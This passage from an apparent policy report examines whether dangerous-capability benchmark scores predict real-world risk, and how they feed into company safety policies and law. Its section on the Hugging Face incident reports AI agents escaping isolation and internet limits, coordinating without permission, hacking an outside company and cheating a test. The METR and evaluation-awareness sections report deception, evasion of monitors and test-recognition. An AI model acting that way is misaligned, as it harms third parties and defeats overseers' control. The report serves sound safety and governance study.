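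The calculation assumes that past records are comparable and that whatever drove progress will continue at the same pace. It also assumes that the curve is symmetric, so that going from 50% to 90% takes as long as going from 10% to 50%. A few faulty or extremely hard tasks in a benchmark will break that pattern near the top. An S-curve never reaches 100%, so a projected date for 100% depends on how the owners round.

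Because each projection starts at the latest record, any luck in that record affects the whole forecast. If a model scored 60% but its true score was 49%, a plausible error for MakeMeSay, the projection in the example above would be about four months early. The exponential curve that the owners use for the time horizon never slows down, so small differences in the doubling time become large differences within a few years.

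Another approach is to forecast in two steps, first predicting a general measure of capability and then using it to predict a benchmark score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares this method with predicting the score directly from a release date. The two-step method can draw on results from many benchmarks, which would help with a test like RepliBench that few people run. But it assumes that general capability and the dangerous skill will stay correlated.

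Forecasts of the general index are already uncertain. Ho and colleagues extended their trend three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks. Their 95% interval ran from 2.6 to 30 weeks, and they called the forecast naive because it leaves out what causes the trend. Anyone who bases policy on TakeOverBench's curves should expect at least that much uncertainty, and probably more, because each curve relies on a single benchmark.

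### Do danger scores just track general capability?

If models improve at nearly everything together, separate scores for biology, chemistry and hacking may mostly measure the same thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this for benchmarks that claim to measure safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks and calculated the weighted combination that best captured the differences between the models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as a general capability score. Then they checked whether it ranked the models in the same order as each safety benchmark did.

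They arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models looked less safe.

| Test | What it covers | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% (with accuracy on the same questions) |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Resistance to attacks on safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
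| Machiavelli | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biology | Knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. Ren and colleagues mainly worried that a company could train a bigger model, watch its scores on tests like ETHICS rise, and advertise the result as progress on safety. Leaderboards of dangerous capabilities can mislead in a different way, because rising scores in biology, chemistry and hacking look like three separate warnings when they may all come from a rise in general capability. The danger is still real, since a model that learns more about everything also learns more about pathogens.

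The results also suggest that the Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers worked, chose sensible components for its later Risk Index. Scores for Machiavelli, calibration and jailbreak resistance all track general capability less closely than scores on the knowledge tests do. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first for capability and ninth for risk, as one would expect if the index measures something other than capability.

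These correlations are from 2024, and the models ranged from a tiny version of Qwen to much larger systems. Almost any two tests will rank the models in such a mixed group similarly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives the same warning about its own more recent figures, which show a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (0.79 within a field and 0.68 across fields). Agreement is probably weaker among the few models at the top at any one time, which are the ones a government cares about most.

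Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one component, general capability, captures about half of the variation in scores. A much smaller second component, only borderline significant, separates models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The models that score highest on this second component are all versions of Claude.

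Models may improve at everything together because they have a single underlying ability, or because developers are working on many separate abilities at once, since customers want them all. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second explanation. The difference matters for dangerous capabilities because a general index would reflect progress in virology, even if nobody tested virology, if there were a single underlying ability. If the abilities are separate, a model could suddenly become much better at virology because its developer had bought biology data, and the general index would barely move.

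*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses four capability axes instead of one. The WMDP biology and chemistry tests fall on the same axis as ordinary science questions and FrontierMath, while long agent tasks fall on a separate one. So a test of dangerous knowledge adds little to a good science test, but neither can replace a test of whether a model can complete long tasks. The result is tentative because the team had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of benchmark and test-taker, and had to add assumptions about the order of some models and human groups before most runs of the calculation agreed.

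The same team tried a version in which a task requires every skill at once, so that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. That is closer to how many threat models work, but the calculation didn't converge. With so little data, this failure is not evidence for or against real tasks needing all the skills together. The usual indices still assume that strengths can offset weaknesses, and nobody has yet shown from benchmark scores that this is safe to assume for dangerous work.

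### What an index for one field adds

An index for a single field is most useful when compared with the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes such indices for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well on other tests.

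Epoch AI had to add 34 hacking benchmarks because the general collection contained almost none. A rise in the general index is therefore only indirect evidence about hacking ability. The separate Cyber index can show that a model or a company's models are unusually strong at hacking. But it can't show whether hacking ability has grown faster than general capability over the long term, because Epoch AI scales each field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

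SecureBio's index could help in the same way if readers saw it next to a general one. A model that scored well above its expected level in biology would deserve closer testing, even if another model had a higher biology score. If a model scored well below its expected level, its developer might have removed dangerous material from the training data, or the model might have refused many of the questions. The separate scores and refusal rates would help readers distinguish between these explanations.

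The comparison fails for models that do only one thing. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field. For example, the genome models that researchers used to design working bacteriophages can't answer most of the questions in these benchmarks, so an index built for chatbots would rank them at the bottom or leave them out.

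## Whether higher scores mean greater danger in the world

To find out whether higher scores mean greater danger, researchers have to compare the scores with what happens outside the benchmark. In biology, the best comparison so far is a laboratory trial with novices. In hacking, researchers can look at attacks on increasingly realistic networks and at real break-ins.

### Expert-level scores and novices in a laboratory

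By mid-2025, leading models were outscoring experts on several biology benchmarks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models helped beginners with practical work. They chose the models for their scores on tests such as ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, so the trial is a fairly direct check on whether high-scoring models help beginners in a laboratory.

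The trial ran for eight weeks in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. In one, 76 people could use the internet but no AI models. In the other, 77 people could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone had an equipped laboratory, but nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. Their five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

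The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so there is no sign that AI helped novices finish the whole sequence.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy through several rounds of growth), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Those 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has also completed the earlier ones.

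Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 out of 1,000 such novices would finish without AI, about 87 would finish with it, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 46 to 155. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main measure because the researchers chose it after the trial.

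### Old models and inexperienced users

For these novices and these models, the trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

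The result is still a good reason not to assume that a model that outscores experts gives expert help to anyone who asks. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. Both figures were too high, and the AI group did not show the expected advantage.

The researchers' records suggest some reasons. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what to do with one's hands. A beginner in a laboratory also has to notice a problem and work out how to describe it, whereas a benchmark question comes with a clear description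 written by an expert.

The trial is much weaker evidence about skilled users. Trained biologists can catch a model's mistakes and ask better questions, and SecureBio's laboratory work suggests that AI-written protocols can be useful to experienced users. The trial is also weak evidence about newer models, because the models it tested are now more than a year old and biology scores have kept rising. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

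The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt would be. Participants had a ready-made laboratory, did not have to obtain materials from suppliers, and did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders and had a representative on the advisory board. AI companies would benefit from a finding of no effect, but the advance registration and blind assessment left little room for that interest to influence the main result.

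A regulator therefore can't conclude from this trial that the latest models are harmless when novices use them, or from SecureBio's dashboard that they are dangerous. Repeating the trial with current models would help show which is true, and running it with trained biologists would fill an even larger gap in the evidence.

### From hacking puzzles to company networks

Hacking is easier to check than biology because researchers can build a simulated network, called a *cyber range*, and let a model attack it. UK AISI built its ranges because capture-the-flag puzzles like those in Cybench test skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first time a model completed one of these ranges, in April 2026. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) pursues realism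 differently, basing its 898 tasks on flaws in real software. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the most recent range.

| Test | What the model has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's expert-level puzzles | Use particular hacking skills to find a flag | Claude Mythos Preview: 73% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack | Claude Mythos Preview: 157 of 898 tasks; GPT-5.5: 120 |
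| The Last Ones | Take over a small, weakly defended company network in 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts, and 6 of 10 for a newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Break into a better-secured network with no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

Success on the puzzles did carry over to the ranges. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles. A year later, the model that solved 73% of them was also the first to take over the simulated company. But the puzzles were close to saturation. UK AISI found that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest puzzles every time, even on a small budget.

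Zero Energy showed a much clearer difference between models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, which is cheap for an attack on a company. UK AISI designs the tests and sees results before the public, yet it was this wrong about the next few months, so a leaderboard's projections deserve even less confidence.

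The range was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), its computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. UK AISI had to switch off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models skip part of the intended route. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. However, UK AISI expects that larger budgets, better agent software or a human guiding the model could improve the models' results.

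The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called for action in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders in the simulation is less reassuring for organisations with those weaker networks.

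### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. They then ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

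The scale became clear only after an outside investigation. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators were two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

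The agents were trying to do well on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Early accounts suggested that the break-in helped the agents cheat, but OpenAI later found that it did not improve the score. Many agents already had the right answers by other improper means, but they continued because they had read ExploitGym's public description and believed the grader would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's internal grader did not check this. Someone who saw only the final score would not have known that the agents had attacked another company.

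### What the scores had warned of

Public scores gave some warning of the skill involved. ExploitGym's results came out in May, two months before the break-in, and showed that models could turn flaws in real software into working attacks. The models often exploited a different flaw from the one in the task. GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 tasks, but Wang and colleagues counted only 120 as successes because it had used a different flaw in the other 90. That rule is sensible for comparing models on the same problem, but the 210 figure is more relevant to someone worried about break-ins.

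The scores gave much less warning of what the agents would do with that skill. The model behind most of the attack had no public score because OpenAI had never released it. Agents in the ExploitGym experiments worked alone, and in the main comparison they had at most two hours per task. In July, hundreds of agents shared discoveries and divided up the work over several days, which OpenAI thinks made them far more capable than any single agent. A count of solved tasks also doesn't measure whether an agent stayed within the limits of its assignment.

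A model that scores low on a test can still take part in a real intrusion. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private test data into a public dataset. The same model later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the hardest test. The two cases are not equivalent, because the internal model led the July attack and the agents could use each other's discoveries.

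Attackers outside the AI companies are using these systems too. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Such reports suggest that AI matters in real attacks, but they are hard to relate to leaderboard scores unless investigators establish which model the attackers used and what the attackers could have done without it.

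### Access, safeguards and defenders

Two models with the same hacking score can pose very different risks if one is available to everyone and the other only to a few approved researchers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 2026) reports British and American government tests of the hacking abilities of a model that anyone can download. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it or block a suspicious customer, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Leaderboards would be more useful if they also stated who can use each model.

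Safeguards can make an even larger difference. Wang and colleagues ran their main ExploitGym experiments through programmes that give approved researchers access without the usual filters. When they turned OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5 and used their normal instructions, the filters blocked every attempt. The model's score is therefore zero instead of 120 for an ordinary customer who doesn't try to get around the filters.

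Defences on the target matter as well. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues had switched off the standard protections that make software flaws harder to exploit. They then repeated the successful attacks with those protections on:

| Model | Successful attacks without standard protections | Of those, still successful with protections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
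| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |

The protections reduced GPT-5.4's successes by 94% but Claude Mythos Preview's by only 71%. Policymakers therefore cannot estimate a model's success against protected software by reducing its benchmark score by a fixed percentage. If this pattern holds for newer models, the danger could grow faster than scores on unprotected software, because better models would find more attacks and the defences would stop a smaller share of them.

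The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated cyberattack, had no human defenders, and a model could set off any number of alarms without consequences. UK AISI therefore could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. A rising score may therefore mean better attacks, better defences or both, depending on who gets access to the model first and how quickly organisations fix the flaws they find.

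### Models that recognise a test

A score is also a poor guide to real behaviour if a model acts differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) worked with two researchers from UK AISI to measure this recognition in 12 models. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and agent work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to each model and asked up to five questions about each one, such as whether its purpose was practical or to measure performance. A record scored 0.8 if four of five answers pointed to a test.

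The researchers summarised the results with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen test record than to a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

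The small differences between models are less reliable. All the models tended to judge records written by Claude as more like real use. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a record explained about 11% of the variation in scores on real-use records. They developed a correction, but the scores of 0.76 to 0.89 don't include it. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models therefore means little, while the 0.13 improvement from older to newer Claude models is harder to dismiss.

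Li and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so otherwise. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Other researchers have examined models' internal activity instead of questioning them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical method could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it covers, with an AUROC above 0.7. The activity differs even when the models don't mention a difference.

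None of these measurements shows that a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments cited by Li and colleagues. When researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to test recognition, the models' safety-related behaviour shifted. Test recognition has already affected at least one safety assessment, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge how well-behaved a leading model was because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

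A model can't get a high virology score by deliberately underperforming, so high capability scores remain valid as long as the model didn't cheat. Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, because a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The model may take harmful actions because it believes they have no real consequences, or it may look for ways to satisfy the grader. In the Hugging Face incident, agents knew they were taking a test and attacked a real company partly because of what they believed about how the test was scored. Test recognition can therefore lead to a harmless-looking leaderboard score or to a reckless act during the test.

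### METR's inside assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* took an approach almost opposite to that of a leaderboard. METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR had access to the companies' internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and the companies told METR how they monitored the models. METR then weighed three questions together.

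| Question | Main evidence | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and companies' accounts of their own use | They could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents |
| Motive: would they try something harmful? | Incidents at companies, cheating in tests and the incentives created by training | They routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no extreme attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
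| Opportunity: could they get away with it? | Details of monitoring systems and tests of whether people could defeat them | Monitoring caught many harmful acts, but its quality varied |

Much of this evidence could never come from a benchmark. For example, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Because current models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, METR judged that they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. A leaderboard could have shown the models' hacking scores, but not this weakness in the monitoring or why it was hard to exploit.

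METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. It also expected the danger to grow substantially within months. Four months after the assessment period, agents at OpenAI, one of the four companies, were coordinating without permission and attacking outsiders because they were stuck on difficult tasks. OpenAI contained them once it understood what was happening, but they had already been active for days. One incident can't prove that METR's method is reliable, but METR's warning was much closer to what happened than anything a reader could have inferred from a hacking score.

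The method has drawbacks that a leaderboard avoids. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, as they do with its later assessment of Anthropic. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is little use to anyone asking which has the safest models. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor important to the overall assessment, partly because it needs companies to keep cooperating.

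The companies could not veto the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could remove private information about themselves. METR disclosed a removal only when it thought the missing material mattered to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. If a future report covers only three companies, readers may not be able to tell whether the fourth never took part or left after seeing what METR had found.

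## How the collections reach governance decisions

In the best-documented cases, test results influence decisions through other documents, such as expert reviews, government reports, company safety policies and laws. Somebody selects and interprets the results at every step, so a score can affect a decision even if the decision-makers have never looked at a leaderboard.

### Expert reviews and government reports

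The broadest review is the *International AI Safety Report*, a series governments started after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They summarise research for policymakers but don't recommend specific policies. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

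The review includes a clear case of test results leading to a decision. Several companies chose to add safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Ministers who read the review therefore learn why a low score may be falsely reassuring.

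People who build leaderboards also take part in such reviews. The writing group included Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, and SecureBio's Seth Donoughe was an informal reviewer. This gave them a chance to correct misreadings of test results before ministers saw them, though it doesn't show that the review relied on their leaderboards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a more direct route to governance decisions, because the institute is a government organisation. The institute has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023, and the report relies mainly on those tests. Success rates on its self-replication tests, for example, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The report uses outside data for a few findings, such as its estimate that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones.

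The report also cites a study of people using AI, a kind of evidence that leaderboards lack. Non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, and those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (2.8 to 7.9, presumably a 95% interval). Carrying out a protocol is harder than writing one, as the novices in the Massachusetts laboratory trial found.

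In its report, the UK AI Security Institute chose to show general trends without comparing particular models or developers, and it warns against treating them as a forecast. A minister could use the report to decide that hacking deserves more attention, but couldn't tell from it which company to contact.

### Scores as thresholds in company policies

A company's safety policy can require action when a model reaches a certain score. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies, nine of which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Most of these thresholds describe what a model could help someone do. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. No single benchmark can establish this, so staff have to weigh several kinds of evidence.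 Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as more flexible while people are still learning how to assess these risks.

METR names two exceptions, xAI and Magic, that rely heavily on benchmarks. Magic, which develops AI for programming, set a threshold of 50% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. If a model scored higher at the end of a training run, Magic would have to add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and safeguards to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. A company can use LiveCodeBench this way to decide when its models are strong enough to need dangerous-capability tests, even though the benchmark doesn't measure danger itself.

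By July 2025, many models would have passed that threshold. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists LiveCodeBench scores for 18 models, 12 of them above 50%. One was Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. It scored 86.8% when it reasoned at length and 51.9% when it didn't, so it would have passed a 60% threshold only when it reasoned at length. Magic's low threshold is a minor fault, because a false alarm only means that the company prepares its tests early. METR still listed the policy in December 2025.

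xAI's thresholds have changed more. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft that suggested a limit of, for example, 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test. That was below the expert average, and the best AI models at the time scored 35.4%. The purpose was to reduce misuse, so a lower score was better. A model that knew as much virology as its competitors could stay under the limit only by refusing questions or having its answers filtered.

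xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) followed in August and promised "quantitative thresholds". By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had two of them. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a private biology and chemistry test, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, the honesty test that two of the leaderboards also use. xAI listed the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench among its benchmarks too, but set no limit on either. Both numbers therefore concerned safeguards and behaviour, and neither limited what the underlying model could do.

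SecureBio, which owns a leaderboard, helped write the private test and identify the steps in making a biological weapon where xAI restricts help. It therefore influenced the company's rule directly, without anyone needing to consult the leaderboard.

The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". The MASK limit was also lenient, since a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would pass. The limit of 1 in 20 was much stricter, but if each rewording of a refused question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 times would be more likely than not to get one.

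xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, names no benchmark and contains no numerical threshold. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins, and it leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company still runs tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, covers weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. But METR's description of xAI as heavily reliant on benchmarks no longer fits the published framework. The company has changed its name as well, to SpaceXAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

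There is a good case for the change, because staff who use judgement can discount a badly designed test, which they couldn't do under a fixed limit. But outsiders can't check an overall judgement, whereas they could have checked a model against the MASK limit, since MASK is public.

The rule closest to reading a leaderboard comes from G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi. G42 presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that testers have found to be definitely below the threshold. Suppose the other model scored 40% and G42's scored 35%, but G42's harness had lowered its model's score by 10 points. Without that loss, G42's model would have scored 45%, and the presumption would not apply. This rule is riskier than Magic's, which uses scores to start an investigation, because under G42's rule a low score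 can end one.

### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that they hoped developers would adopt. It has two kinds of threshold. A *red line* marks an unacceptable risk, and a *yellow line* is an early warning. The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed basic tests for models below it and more rigorous checks for models above it. The two lines create three zones:

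| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Above the red line | Suspend development, release or both until the risk is low enough |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" as one of its red lines for biology and pairs it with two benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. WMDP-Bio tests for this real-world effect only through multiple-choice questions. Its scores also rise with general capability, so a better model could seem to approach the red line without removing any real obstacle for an attacker. The framework therefore asks assessors to consider where people will use a model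 and who might cause harm, as well as what the model can do, which is the only one of the three that a benchmark helps assess.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the lines to the same 18 models and found none in the red zone. No model crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion. Models scored high in biology and chemistry, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone there. It said that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling, and the high scores did not lead to a restriction.

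The same assessment took some of its general capability scores from OpenCompass, a public leaderboard that covers subjects such as mathematics and coding. The laboratory ran the missing tests itself with OpenCompass's default settings. These scores provided background on how capable the models were, while separate risk tests determined the zones. This is a sensible way to use a leaderboard, but a leaderboard of dangerous capabilities would be harder to use this way if its scores came from tests run with different settings.

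The framework is voluntary, but its influence may grow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models that anyone can download. Concordia AI wrote the open-weight framework with the developer Z.ai, which in 2025 had published nothing about dangerous-capability tests of its leading model.

### What the law asks for

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that legislators use company policies as a source and point of reference. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer chooses the tests and the thresholds for catastrophic risk, but must explain in the framework how it defines and assesses those thresholds. The law describes catastrophic risk as contributing to the death or serious injury of more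 than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

When a large developer releases a new leading model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. These summaries could fill some of the empty cells on leaderboards. Summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its models go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, so they may never be published.

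The duty to comply gives companies an incentive to keep numerical limits out of their frameworks. If a company writes "less than 1 in 20" into its framework, it may break the law by releasing a model that answers 1 in 10. Promising an overall judgement instead carries less legal risk. xAI's framework of December 2025 cited the Californian law and contained two numbers, and the next version had none. xAI has not given legal risk as the reason, and the law may have had nothing to do with the change, since the new version also borrows much of its structure from European rules.

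The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate other models, and benchmark results are among the criteria it considers. Developers must evaluate models in this group with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing.

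A Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties, and METR quotes its main provisions. Developers who sign it define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one their model has not yet reached. They run light tests, which can be automated, at set points during a model's life. They must carry out a full assessment before release, and may have to carry out others depending on the light test results. Full assessments must meet much higher standards: testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation and reduce the chance that a model deliberately hides its abilities. Developers must also update their report on their most capable models at least every six months.

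Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself, either to investigate systemic risks or when a developer's documents don't show whether the developer complies. It can therefore treat a worrying leaderboard score as a reason to test the model, without having to trust the score.

In the United States, NIST has taken an early step by asking for comments on benchmark practice. Its AI centre, CAISI, also tests models itself, as it did with Kimi K3. These tests could eventually give American officials results they understand better than those copied from other sources.

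### Four uses and their errors

A government can use a score to decide where to look, to request a test, to compare developers or to trigger a legal duty. The consequences of a mistake grow in that order, and so does the quality of evidence a government needs.

| Use | Example | Most harmful error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to look | A science adviser reads a trend report | Overlooking a danger because nobody tested it or the result is old | Rough scores with dates, and visible gaps |
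| Requesting a test | Magic's threshold on LiveCodeBench | A low score that wrongly prevents a closer look | A cheap, consistent test and a cautious threshold |
| Comparing developers | A safety ranking of companies | An error that affects some companies more than others | Identical conditions, independent runs and error margins |
| Triggering a legal duty | A limit above which a company may not release a model | Any error near the limit, including a deliberate one | A demonstrated link to harm and repeated tests that the company can't control |

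Even TakeOverBench's uneven data can help advisers decide where to look. An adviser who sees that the self-proliferation record is 13 months old can ask a government institute whether newer models do better. If they don't, the adviser has lost a few hours. An omission is worse, because an adviser who sees no row for deception may never ask about it.

*Requesting a test* calls for a low threshold, because missing a dangerous model is usually far worse than testing a harmless one. Suppose 5 of 100 models deserve a full evaluation. A strict threshold selects 5 models, 3 of them correctly. A looser one selects 25, including all 5 that deserve it. The looser threshold finds 2 more dangerous models but requires 20 more evaluations, so it is better if missing one dangerous model is worse than running ten extra evaluations.

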